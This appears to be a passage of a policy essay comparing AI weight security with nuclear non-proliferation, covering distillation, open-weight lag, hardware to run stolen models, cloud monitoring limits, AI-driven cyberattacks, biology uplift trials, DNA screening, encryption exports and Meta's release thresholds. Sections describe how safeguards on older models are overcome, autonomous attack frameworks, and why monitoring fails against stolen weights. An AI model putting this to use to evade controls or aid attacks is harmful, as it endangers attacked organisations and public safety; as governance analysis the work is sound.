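Training is also becoming easier to spread across distant computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on several continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one project, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than the trillion-parameter models of late 2026, so large data centres still matter. But if the method scales up, inspectors would have no single building to look for.

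### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's outputs, gives a developer some of the stronger model's abilities without its weights and with less compute than the stronger model required. The stronger model's developer has already done the work of finding good answers, and the imitator only has to copy them. By contrast, using another country's enriched uranium does not improve the buyer's own centrifuges.

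American developers say this is happening on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI repeated its earlier accusation against DeepSeek that month. Both companies compete with those they accused and have argued for tighter controls on China, so their claims deserve some caution.

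Even if the figures are right, distillation replaces only part of the training. If each exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens. A large model trains on trillions, so the copied answers would be well under 1 per cent of the total. The imitator still needs enough chips to train a model that can handle language and code in general. The copied answers are most useful late in training, when a small amount of good material can noticeably improve skills such as programming.

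Distillation also weakens rules based on training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a loophole in which a company trains a very large model, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that falls below the legal threshold.

### How many months the barrier buys

Once a developer publishes the weights of a model with a given ability, others can get that ability without training a model themselves. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly measures how long the training barrier lasts.

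Two recent estimates of that lag differ by a factor of about two. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores and put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity and estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

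Timing probably explains part of the difference. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, after Epoch AI's estimate and before Raschka's. The lag drops suddenly when a strong open-weight model appears, then grows until the next one, so an estimate depends on its date.

The two estimates also measure different abilities. Raschka's figure comes from a general index. An open-weight model can do well on average while being weaker at hacking, especially one like K3.1 Pro, whose developer cut material about cyberattacks from its training. General indexes may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models if the models' developers concentrate on well-known tests. For example, K3.1 Pro was far behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the harder of Amazon's two private software tests. Six months may therefore be a better guide than three for difficult, specialised tasks.

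Neither figure includes models that developers have trained but not released, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer. Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The three-month figure thus depends on one Chinese company's decision to release its model's weights.

Moonshot's lag of only three months doesn't show that American chip controls have achieved little, because the Chinese company might have been ahead by now if it could have bought as many chips as it liked. It might also have relied on chips that were smuggled, rented or legally imported, in which case the lag is better evidence of how well the controls were enforced than of whether chip controls can work.

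The delay that training compute imposes is short by nuclear standards. A capable state that starts a centrifuge programme needs several years to produce material for one bomb, and its success does not give the bomb to anyone else. The training barrier currently lasts three to seven months, and then it ends for every country and group that has enough chips to run the model.

### Whether to copy the nuclear model

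In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that the comparison with uranium does more harm than good. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get without them, and the two argue that AI has no such input. Smugglers get round the chip controls, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips. Kahn and Horowitz think export controls give a government time but can't stop a technology from spreading.

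They also argue that restricting AI costs much more than restricting enrichment plants, because AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that even a crude, old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, and a second-best model is just less useful than the best one. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

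*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published three months earlier, made the opposing case. It proposed that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming each chip and its recipient, and would report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would check that owners had destroyed the chips they declared obsolete. The paper's main evidence that chips are worth controlling this closely is a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests.

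The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues want chip controls to keep large numbers of chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but do not expect them to hold back a superpower. They say that the checks would reduce smuggling without ending it. Kahn and Horowitz mainly dispute that AI can be stopped from spreading between countries, and the evidence since 2025 favours them, because Chinese open-weight models have stayed close to the frontier despite the controls.

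That evidence is also a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues. A terrorist group that can't get 10,000 chips doesn't need to train a model if Moonshot publishes one. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this in principle, since they also call for protecting weights, but chip controls can't make up for weights that a developer publishes.

Kahn and Horowitz's point about degrees is weaker than it looks, because a particular dangerous task may have a threshold even though AI in general becomes more useful gradually. A model that is just good enough to guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous whether or not a better model exists.

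For rival superpowers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead. They expect a state that fears another's bid for AI dominance to sabotage it, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Large data centres are hard to hide and expensive to bury. But the attacks on Iran in 2025 did much more damage to its enrichment plants than to its enriched uranium. Similarly, an attack on a data centre could stop a training run, but it would not destroy a finished model if a copy existed elsewhere.

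## What a leaked model still needs

Anyone with a copy of a model still needs hardware to run it and must then act on its output. The argument's fifth line, that secrecy about weights is not backed by an equally strong barrier, holds only if neither step requires anything scarce.

### Eight chips for one copy

To run at full speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The memory required is

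M = N·b + U·m,

where N is the number of parameters, b the bytes that each one takes up, U the number of tasks the model handles at once and m the working memory for each task.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about 190 gigabytes of memory each (later versions have more), so six of them would hold the weights. Servers usually come with eight, which leaves about 520 gigabytes for working memory. The memory each task needs varies with the model and the length of the task, but if each takes 5 gigabytes, one server can handle about 100 tasks at once.

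Mistral trained Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, on 3,800 chips of the same generation. Running one copy of such a model takes eight chips, about 0.2 per cent of that number. At the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier, eight chips rent for $40 an hour, so running a stolen model for a weekend would cost about $2,000.

| Copies running | Tasks at once | Chips | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
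| 1 | 100 | 8 | $350,000 |
| 475 | 47,500 | 3,800 (the whole training cluster) | $170 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 8,000 | $350 million |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 40,000 | $1.75 billion |

Running a thousand copies takes 8,000 chips, more than twice as many as the training run used. Export controls could make it hard for a hostile group to assemble that many, but they are very unlikely to stop it from getting the eight it needs for one copy. After a leak, chip controls limit how widely someone can use the model much more than whether they can use it at all.

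The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on nine Blackwell chips. Moonshot advises running the model on 64 or more, but the other 55 presumably make it faster and let it serve more people, neither of which matters much to a thief with a few tasks in mind.

A patient user could even do without AI chips. Many large models now use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, uses about 32 billion. The computer has to read those weights from memory each time, which limits its speed on a single task to

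tokens per second ≤ B / (A·b),

where B is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second and A is the number of weights in use. An ordinary server with a terabyte of memory might deliver 500 gigabytes per second. At one byte per weight, its limit is about 16 tokens per second, or 1.3 million a day. This is hopeless for a business with many customers, but it is faster than most people read, and controls on AI chips do not cover such a machine.

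### When ability depends on running costs

The calculation so far assumes that a model needs a fixed amount of compute for each task. Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models work for longer before they answer. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that this could make stolen weights less valuable. He cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute on a task can improve performance by the same amount as using three to ten times as much in the first stage of training, although the gains often level off.

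Ord imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while the compute spent on each task grows a hundredfold. A thief avoids the cost of training but must still pay to run the model. If training costs T and running the model costs I, the share of the total that theft saves is

T / (T + I).

With $27 million for training, as estimated earlier for Mistral Large 4, the result depends heavily on how much the thief wants to do:

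| Planned use | Running cost | Share saved by theft | Share saved if running costs rise a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server for a month | $29,000 | 99.9 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 100 servers for a year | $35 million | 44 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

Ord's argument works well for a company that steals a model to compete with its developer, but much less well for someone who needs only a few good answers, and Ord makes an exception for this case. A thief who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may be able to afford heavy spending on inference for a small number of questions. That spending may also bring weaker models up to the necessary standard. In one of Ord's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁷.

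The conclusion has also become more cautious. The abstract of the first version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), said that rapid growth in inference would lower the importance of securing weights. The October version says "somewhat lower", which seems right.

Developers can also use the extra inference during training, which makes the stolen model itself more capable. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. The program used its network to search through thousands of possible moves, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the result of the search. After many rounds, the program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Someone who stole the network but lacked the computing power for the search would still have had a program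 that played at a professional level.

Ord was unsure whether the same process would work for language models. Later evidence suggests that extra training can add a lot of ability to the weights, whether or not developers use this process. Kimi K3, for example, scored much higher on Moonshot's hacking test after further training.

### Models that fit on a desk

Compression reduces the hardware a thief needs. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the memory required, usually with a small loss of quality. Distillation can also pass some of a large model's abilities to a much smaller one.

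| Parameters | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Hardware that would hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | Six Blackwell chips |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Three Blackwell chips |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | A well-equipped laptop |
| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |

The laptop models are much less capable than the trillion-parameter ones, so a thief cannot yet use them as a cheaper substitute. But better training methods keep making models of a given size more capable, which works against the trend that Ord describes.

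Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, concluded from the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek that once a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect its misuse, enforce its safeguards or check what its user is doing. They somewhat overstated how easy it was to run such a model locally. DeepSeek's full model had 671 billion parameters and needed a server with several expensive chips, and the versions that ran on a home computer were much weaker. Still, a small company can afford such a server, and no one outside the building can see what the model is writing.

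### What a cloud company can check

A thief who has no suitable hardware can rent it, which gives the cloud company a chance to notice. Customer checks, which banks call know-your-customer rules, require a company to find out who its clients are before serving them. The American rule of November 2026 on data centre customers is meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, not to find stolen models.

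Finding out what a customer is doing is harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that automated tools could classify work by its power use and memory traffic, and notes that cloud companies already offer tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. But mining looks quite different from AI work. A stolen trillion-parameter model would be harder to detect because running it involves much the same calculations as running Mistral Large 4, which anyone may lawfully do.

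Software could scan the prompts and answers, as AI developers' filters do on their own services. But many businesses rent their own servers to keep their prompts and answers private. Confidential computing, which helps a developer hide weights from intruders, would also hide a thief's work from the cloud company.

Another option is a chip that runs only approved models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* compares this to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that film and music companies use against unauthorised copying, and concedes that DRM has a poor track record.

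The size of a customer's order is the most useful clue. Few companies can supply 8,000 chips to one customer, and they would want to know who was paying. A customer who needs only eight chips attracts much less attention and can choose from many providers. Ord expects customer checks, data centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective as more providers become able to supply inference.

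### Automating AI research

A leaked model could also help its holder build a better one. If an international agreement banned this research, the holder would need chips that no inspector monitored. This requirement looks like a chokepoint similar to fissile material.

It is weaker than it looks, because some research needs very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations in total. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, eight chips would take about five days to perform that many operations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

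Skilled researchers are another scarce input. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so an agreement could keep track of many of them. But if a leaked model can do the research, its holder no longer has to recruit them.

The need for chips would still slow the project down. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more compute to find out which ones work at scale. A secret group could develop promising ideas on a few servers, but testing them at the scale of a frontier model would take a cluster that inspectors had a reasonable chance of finding. This barrier depends on governments agreeing to monitor large clusters, which they have not done.

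### Cyberattacks need little else

An attack on a computer system is almost entirely work that software can do, so a capable model already supplies most of what an attacker needs. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reported a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human direction. Security companies designed these programs to test defences, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers.

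Artex is the framework attracting the most attention, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission's systems in October.

Attackers do not need new models. The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI make decisions during an attack, and its employee Eric Loui said that many of them did well enough with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw.

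Attackers also need less skill of their own. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that a coding agent can now write and run attack scripts on request, and that chatbots can help a beginner install the agent. In RAND's tests, one model built on another model's progress against a system, which saved time and money. If an organisation cleans up only part of a break-in, the next one may therefore be cheaper.

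The cost can be very low. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment that used GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to attack the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in their code before the update reaches users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A thousand dollars would rent the eight-chip server for 25 hours.

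An attacker still needs a target with a weakness. NCSC officials wrote that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks was new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. The attacks generate much suspicious traffic, so defenders can detect them, although the officials warned that later frameworks might generate less.

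This is a real defence but not a chokepoint, because nobody can ration unpatched software the way governments can ration enriched uranium. Each organisation has to protect itself, and an attacker can move on to one that hasn't.

All of these cases involve models that attackers could get without a leak. A leak of a newer closed model would matter most against well-defended targets, where older models fail. It would put attackers some months ahead of open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so the advantage a thief would gain has been shrinking.

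### Biology still needs hands and materials

A model can plan a laboratory procedure, but somebody has to carry it out. In the largest and longest trial of its kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model helps people with almost no laboratory experience.

The study recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. Both groups had four hours of training in how to use AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions, with no instructions beyond the goals and safety training. The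 staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the trial used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants first learned to measure small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. A fifth task was measuring genetic material.

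| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) | 4 of 77 (5.2 per cent) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3 per cent | 68.8 per cent |

AI made no significant difference to completing the core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met that standard when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions.

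The AI group also got further on tasks it didn't finish. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end would be a substantial effect, while the lower end would mean that AI made success less likely.

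The range is wide because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference, but fairly good evidence against a very large effect from the models of that time.

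The participants' experience helps explain why the effect was small. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of tacit knowledge. But more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task experts had expected to depend on personal teaching. Documents and videos may convey more skill than the theory of tacit knowledge implies.

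It is unclear how far the result applies at the end of 2026. The participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and developers have released much stronger ones since. A determined group might include a trained biologist, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes. The trial also made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues caution that their participants might not have been able to set up a laboratory or complete a whole project by themselves.

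### Screening orders for DNA

The materials are the most promising place for a later control. Specialised companies make DNA to order, and many check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to do both. The consortium has estimated that they have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

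Screening of DNA synthesis orders is still mostly voluntary. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order of May 2025 called for a revised policy within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. The UK published guidance in 2024 that companies may choose to follow. A company that screens carefully bears the cost and may lose customers to one that doesn't.

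Tests have found serious gaps in suppliers' screening. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The following year, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team worked with suppliers to improve the software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. AI can therefore weaken screening, but defenders can repair it without changing the model.

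DNA synthesis scores quite well on Sastry and colleagues' tests. A few companies do much of the work, and they see each sequence before they make it. But machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory are spreading. With these, no supplier sees the sequence, so it goes unscreened unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine. Some dangerous pathogens also exist in nature or in laboratory collections, so even universal screening would not cover every route to a weapon. It would be a much better barrier than the current one, but less complete than the need for fissile material.

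### Fissile material still binds

A stolen model is least useful to someone who wants a nuclear weapon. Design work was a tiny part of the cost in the Nth Country Experiment. Even if the model did all of that work for free, a state would still have to build plants to make plutonium or enrich uranium.

A model could speed up the engineering. On Kemp's averages, a state might need about four years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, including two to develop a centrifuge. If a model halved the development time, other governments would have about three years to notice and respond instead of four.

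Pan and Cheng discuss chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and conclude that an approach modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer enough for the risks from AI. That conclusion is reasonable for controlling the models, but it does not mean that safeguards on nuclear material have become less useful. If a model makes weapons knowledge easier to get, preventing nuclear weapons depends more on guarding the material, so inspections matter more.

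Pan and Cheng also mention an indirect danger, that AI could strengthen cyberattacks on nuclear facilities and their suppliers. A terrorist group that can't make fissile material might use a model to help it get past the locks and records that protect someone else's. But AI can also help protect this material. Two American national laboratories are developing a model to look for signs of diversion in data from plants that separate plutonium.

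### Where a later chokepoint exists

The fifth premise is true of some harms and false of others:

| Use of a leaked model | What else the user needs | Later chokepoint |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A target with a weakness, and software that is easy to get | None |
| Running thousands of copies | Thousands of chips | Chips, as long as someone controls or monitors large clusters |
| Automated AI research | Unmonitored chips, and many more of them to test ideas at scale | Chips for the largest experiments, if governments agree to monitor them |
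| Biological weapon | A pathogen or DNA to make one, a laboratory and practical skill | DNA synthesis, but screening has gaps and some routes avoid it |
| Nuclear weapon | Fissile material | Fissile material |

Keeping the weights secret therefore matters most for cyberattacks, judging only by whether any other control exists. It may matter more for biology if the size of the harm also counts. Most cyberattacks do limited damage that the victim can repair, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond its release point, so a barrier that stops nine attempts out of ten could still allow a catastrophe.

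## Which lessons of dual-use control carry over

Only some nuclear control practices depend on a material that inspectors can weigh. The others might also work for AI models. One way to check is to look at how the United States tried to control exports of encryption software in the 1990s, since encryption software is a dual-use technology that involves no material.

### Lessons with and without a material

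Material accounting carries over to chips but not to weights. Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so checking the chips against a register shows whether any are missing. A developer can log which employees and machines have read the weight file, which narrows the list of suspects after a theft. But the log doesn't show how many copies were made, and an intruder with enough privileges may be able to alter it.

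Classification doesn't depend on controlling a material, but it protected the bomb's design fairly well partly because each leak reached few people. Klaus Fuchs gave the American design to one government, which had no wish to share it widely. If one government stole a model's weights and kept them to itself, secrecy would still work against everyone else, but it would no longer work once somebody posted the weights publicly.

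Keeping research secret is harder still. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish results that bore on a chain reaction, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. One study that Hatz reviews found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success. American physicists later withheld their papers on fission, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that such papers had stopped appearing in the journals, guessed why and wrote to Stalin.

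Agreements among suppliers, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, can still work if a few suppliers defect, because each defector sells a limited number of machines. A developer that publishes weights supplies everyone at once, so an agreement to withhold dangerous models fails if even one capable developer publishes such a model, whether because it never joined or by mistake. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

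Such an agreement would also need Chinese members. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without two new American models, more than 20 open-weight models from Chinese companies would have been better than the best Western one that October. An agreement limited to the strongest models is more realistic, because fewer companies can make them and each promise would have to last only until the others caught up.

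Norms and incentives do not depend on a material either. Germany and Japan have no bomb in large part because of political restraint. But most governments saw little use for a bomb, whereas nearly every large company wants a capable AI model, so a norm against having one is hopeless. Developers would give up much less under a norm against publishing models that help people make pathogens, which gives that norm a better chance.

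The incentives that carry over best come from nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Hatz's review includes proposals to borrow from nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for accidents and requires insurance. Other proposals would copy the industry's incident reports, or its rule that operators must show in advance that risks stay below a set level. These measures don't depend on tracking uranium, but they do require a company that regulators can find, so they suit a developer that runs its own model better than the thousands of people who may download one.

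The last lesson is to use the time that controls provide. The fissile material barrier gave governments years, which they used mostly for diplomacy, because no city can be made safe against a nuclear explosion. Controls on AI may provide only months, which is short for diplomacy. But defenders against hacking can use that time to fix flaws, so a month of delay may achieve more there than it did for the bomb. The delay achieves nothing if nobody uses it, as when the US government missed its own deadline for a new policy on DNA screening.

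### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper with no better method must try the keys one by one, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number to try. In the early 1990s US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. From 1992 companies could get permission fairly easily to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys.

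| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

The times are calculated at 90 billion keys per second, roughly the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built for under $250,000 in 1998. In the early 1990s, a government could search keys much faster than an ordinary eavesdropper, so a 40-bit limit let American intelligence agencies read messages that most other people could not.

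The controls failed to contain a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Philip Zimmermann wrote it in 1991, an acquaintance posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon turned up abroad. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover print. Volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version by scanning thousands of pages of its printed source code.

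Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court after the State Department said he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained publication. The court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the case left no binding appellate ruling.

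The new rules of January 2000 let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a one-time review. Anyone could post encryption source code on the internet if they notified the government. The short-lived American control on model weights made a similar concession by exempting published weights, since nobody can license a file that is already public.

The encryption controls did have an effect. Zimmermann's acquaintance could ignore them, but Microsoft and Netscape could not, so for years they sold browsers with weak keys to foreign customers. This mattered because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended relaxing the controls gradually but keeping some, because it saw value in delay.

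But that value was falling. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Software also continued to support the weak versions after the policy ended. In 2015, security researchers showed that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

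Like the controls on encryption, controls on AI weights would probably bind large companies with products to sell but do little against one person with a copy and an internet connection. Until a copy leaks, though, weights are easier to protect than encryption was. The main methods of encryption had been public since the 1970s, so a good programmer in any country could write a strong encryption program, but a programmer working alone cannot produce a frontier model's weights.

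Bernstein's free speech argument may also be weaker for weights, because nobody reads a trillion numbers to learn how a method works, the way programmers read source code.

### Permitting research but restricting its spread

One way to control dual-use technology is to let scientists do the research and have officials decide who may have the results. This approach suited nuclear physics fairly well, because anyone who obtained a leaked finding still needed fissile material to build a bomb.

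AI research often produces the dangerous object itself. A developer who wants to know whether a larger model could break into hospital computer systems finds out by training it. Once the model is trained, a thief could steal and use the file containing its weights, so a rule against releasing the model is only as effective as the security around that file. If a developer withholds a model for two years and the risk of a leak is 5 per cent a year, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the model leaks in that time.

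In an earlier study that Hatz summarises, Toby Ord used the Manhattan Project to argue that even security like that at Los Alamos would let key ideas leak, so rivals would stay close behind. A developer that planned to finish its safety research just before building a powerful model would then have very little time for that research.

Meta, which both develops frontier models and publishes some of them, has separate thresholds for development and release. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, the earlier version of its policy, committed the company to stop development if a model could uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta replaced it in April 2026 with a version that Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described as more rigorous. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out these levels, which Meta assigns before adding safeguards:

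| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot prevent it | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |
| High | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Release the model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
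| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Release the model |

By October 2026 Meta was citing a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so some details may have changed since April.

The April version applies the critical threshold more strictly than its predecessor, because a model can now reach it without being the only way to cause the harm. But it loosens the required response by replacing "stop development" with a test of acceptable risk, which Meta's own executives apply.

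Meta has a critical threshold because withholding a model from release does not always contain it. Meta says that for some models the necessary limits on access to the weights would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", since developers have to work with the model. In its policy on chemical and biological weapons, Meta lists theft of the weights among the dangers that can make a model critical before release.

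Taken literally, that would make almost every high-risk model critical too. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon after release could also do so after a theft, and the thief could remove any safeguards. The two thresholds can differ only if Meta considers theft much less likely than misuse after release. Yet Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification missing from the entry for high-risk models. Before training a model of either kind, a developer should arguably say which of RAND's security levels it has reached.

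Meta's tests do take open release seriously. For a model whose weights it might publish, Meta retrains the model to bring out dangerous abilities and assumes that attackers can do the same. It also starts closer examination early. In hacking, the trigger is a 75 per cent success rate within ten attempts at any category of simple challenge. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

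1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.75,

which gives p ≈ 0.13. A model that solves such a challenge about one time in eight already needs harder tests.

Meta's example for biology is less reassuring. One criterion is that a model refuses or answers safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40 per cent of the time under typical attacks. Refusals can work alongside other protections on Meta's own servers, where the company can watch for repeated attempts, but they protect very little once a user has the weights.

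In July, Meta (2026) reported that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the high threshold before safeguards, and released it after judging that safeguards had lowered the risk. In October, Meta published the weights of the next version, 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model received extra safety training and met the thresholds for release. Version 1.2 was presumably at least as capable as 1.1, so Meta must have had good evidence that the dangerous abilities were weaker or that the safeguards would survive retraining. Meta published a summary with the weights and promised the full evaluation report later. The full report should come before the weights, because nobody can undo their release.

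### How much evidence a release needs

A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability q that its new model is dangerous. It can host the model on its own servers or publish the weights. If the model is safe, hosting brings benefits worth 10 and publishing brings 20, because more people can use and study the model. If the model is dangerous, the developer can withdraw the hosted version after losses of 50, but the published weights stay in circulation and cause losses of 1,000. The expected values are

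hosting: 10(1 − q) − 50q

publishing: 20(1 − q) − 1,000q.

Hosting is better than doing nothing if q is below about 17 per cent. Publishing is better than doing nothing only if q is below about 2 per cent.

Now suppose the developer starts at q = 20 per cent and runs a series of independent tests. A safe model always passes, and a dangerous one passes each test half the time, so each pass halves the odds that the model is dangerous.

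| Tests passed | Chance of danger | Value of hosting | Value of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 per cent | −2 | −184 |
| 1 | 11 per cent | 3.3 | −93 |
| 3 | 3.0 per cent | 8.2 | −11 |
| 4 | 1.5 per cent | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 per cent | 9.5 | 12.1 |

One test is enough to justify hosting, but publishing does not become the best choice until the model has passed five. The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the cut-off. Publishing requires more tests because of the size of the loss that the developer can no longer stop once the weights are public. Real tests also tend to miss the same problems, so five similar tests provide less evidence than five independent ones.

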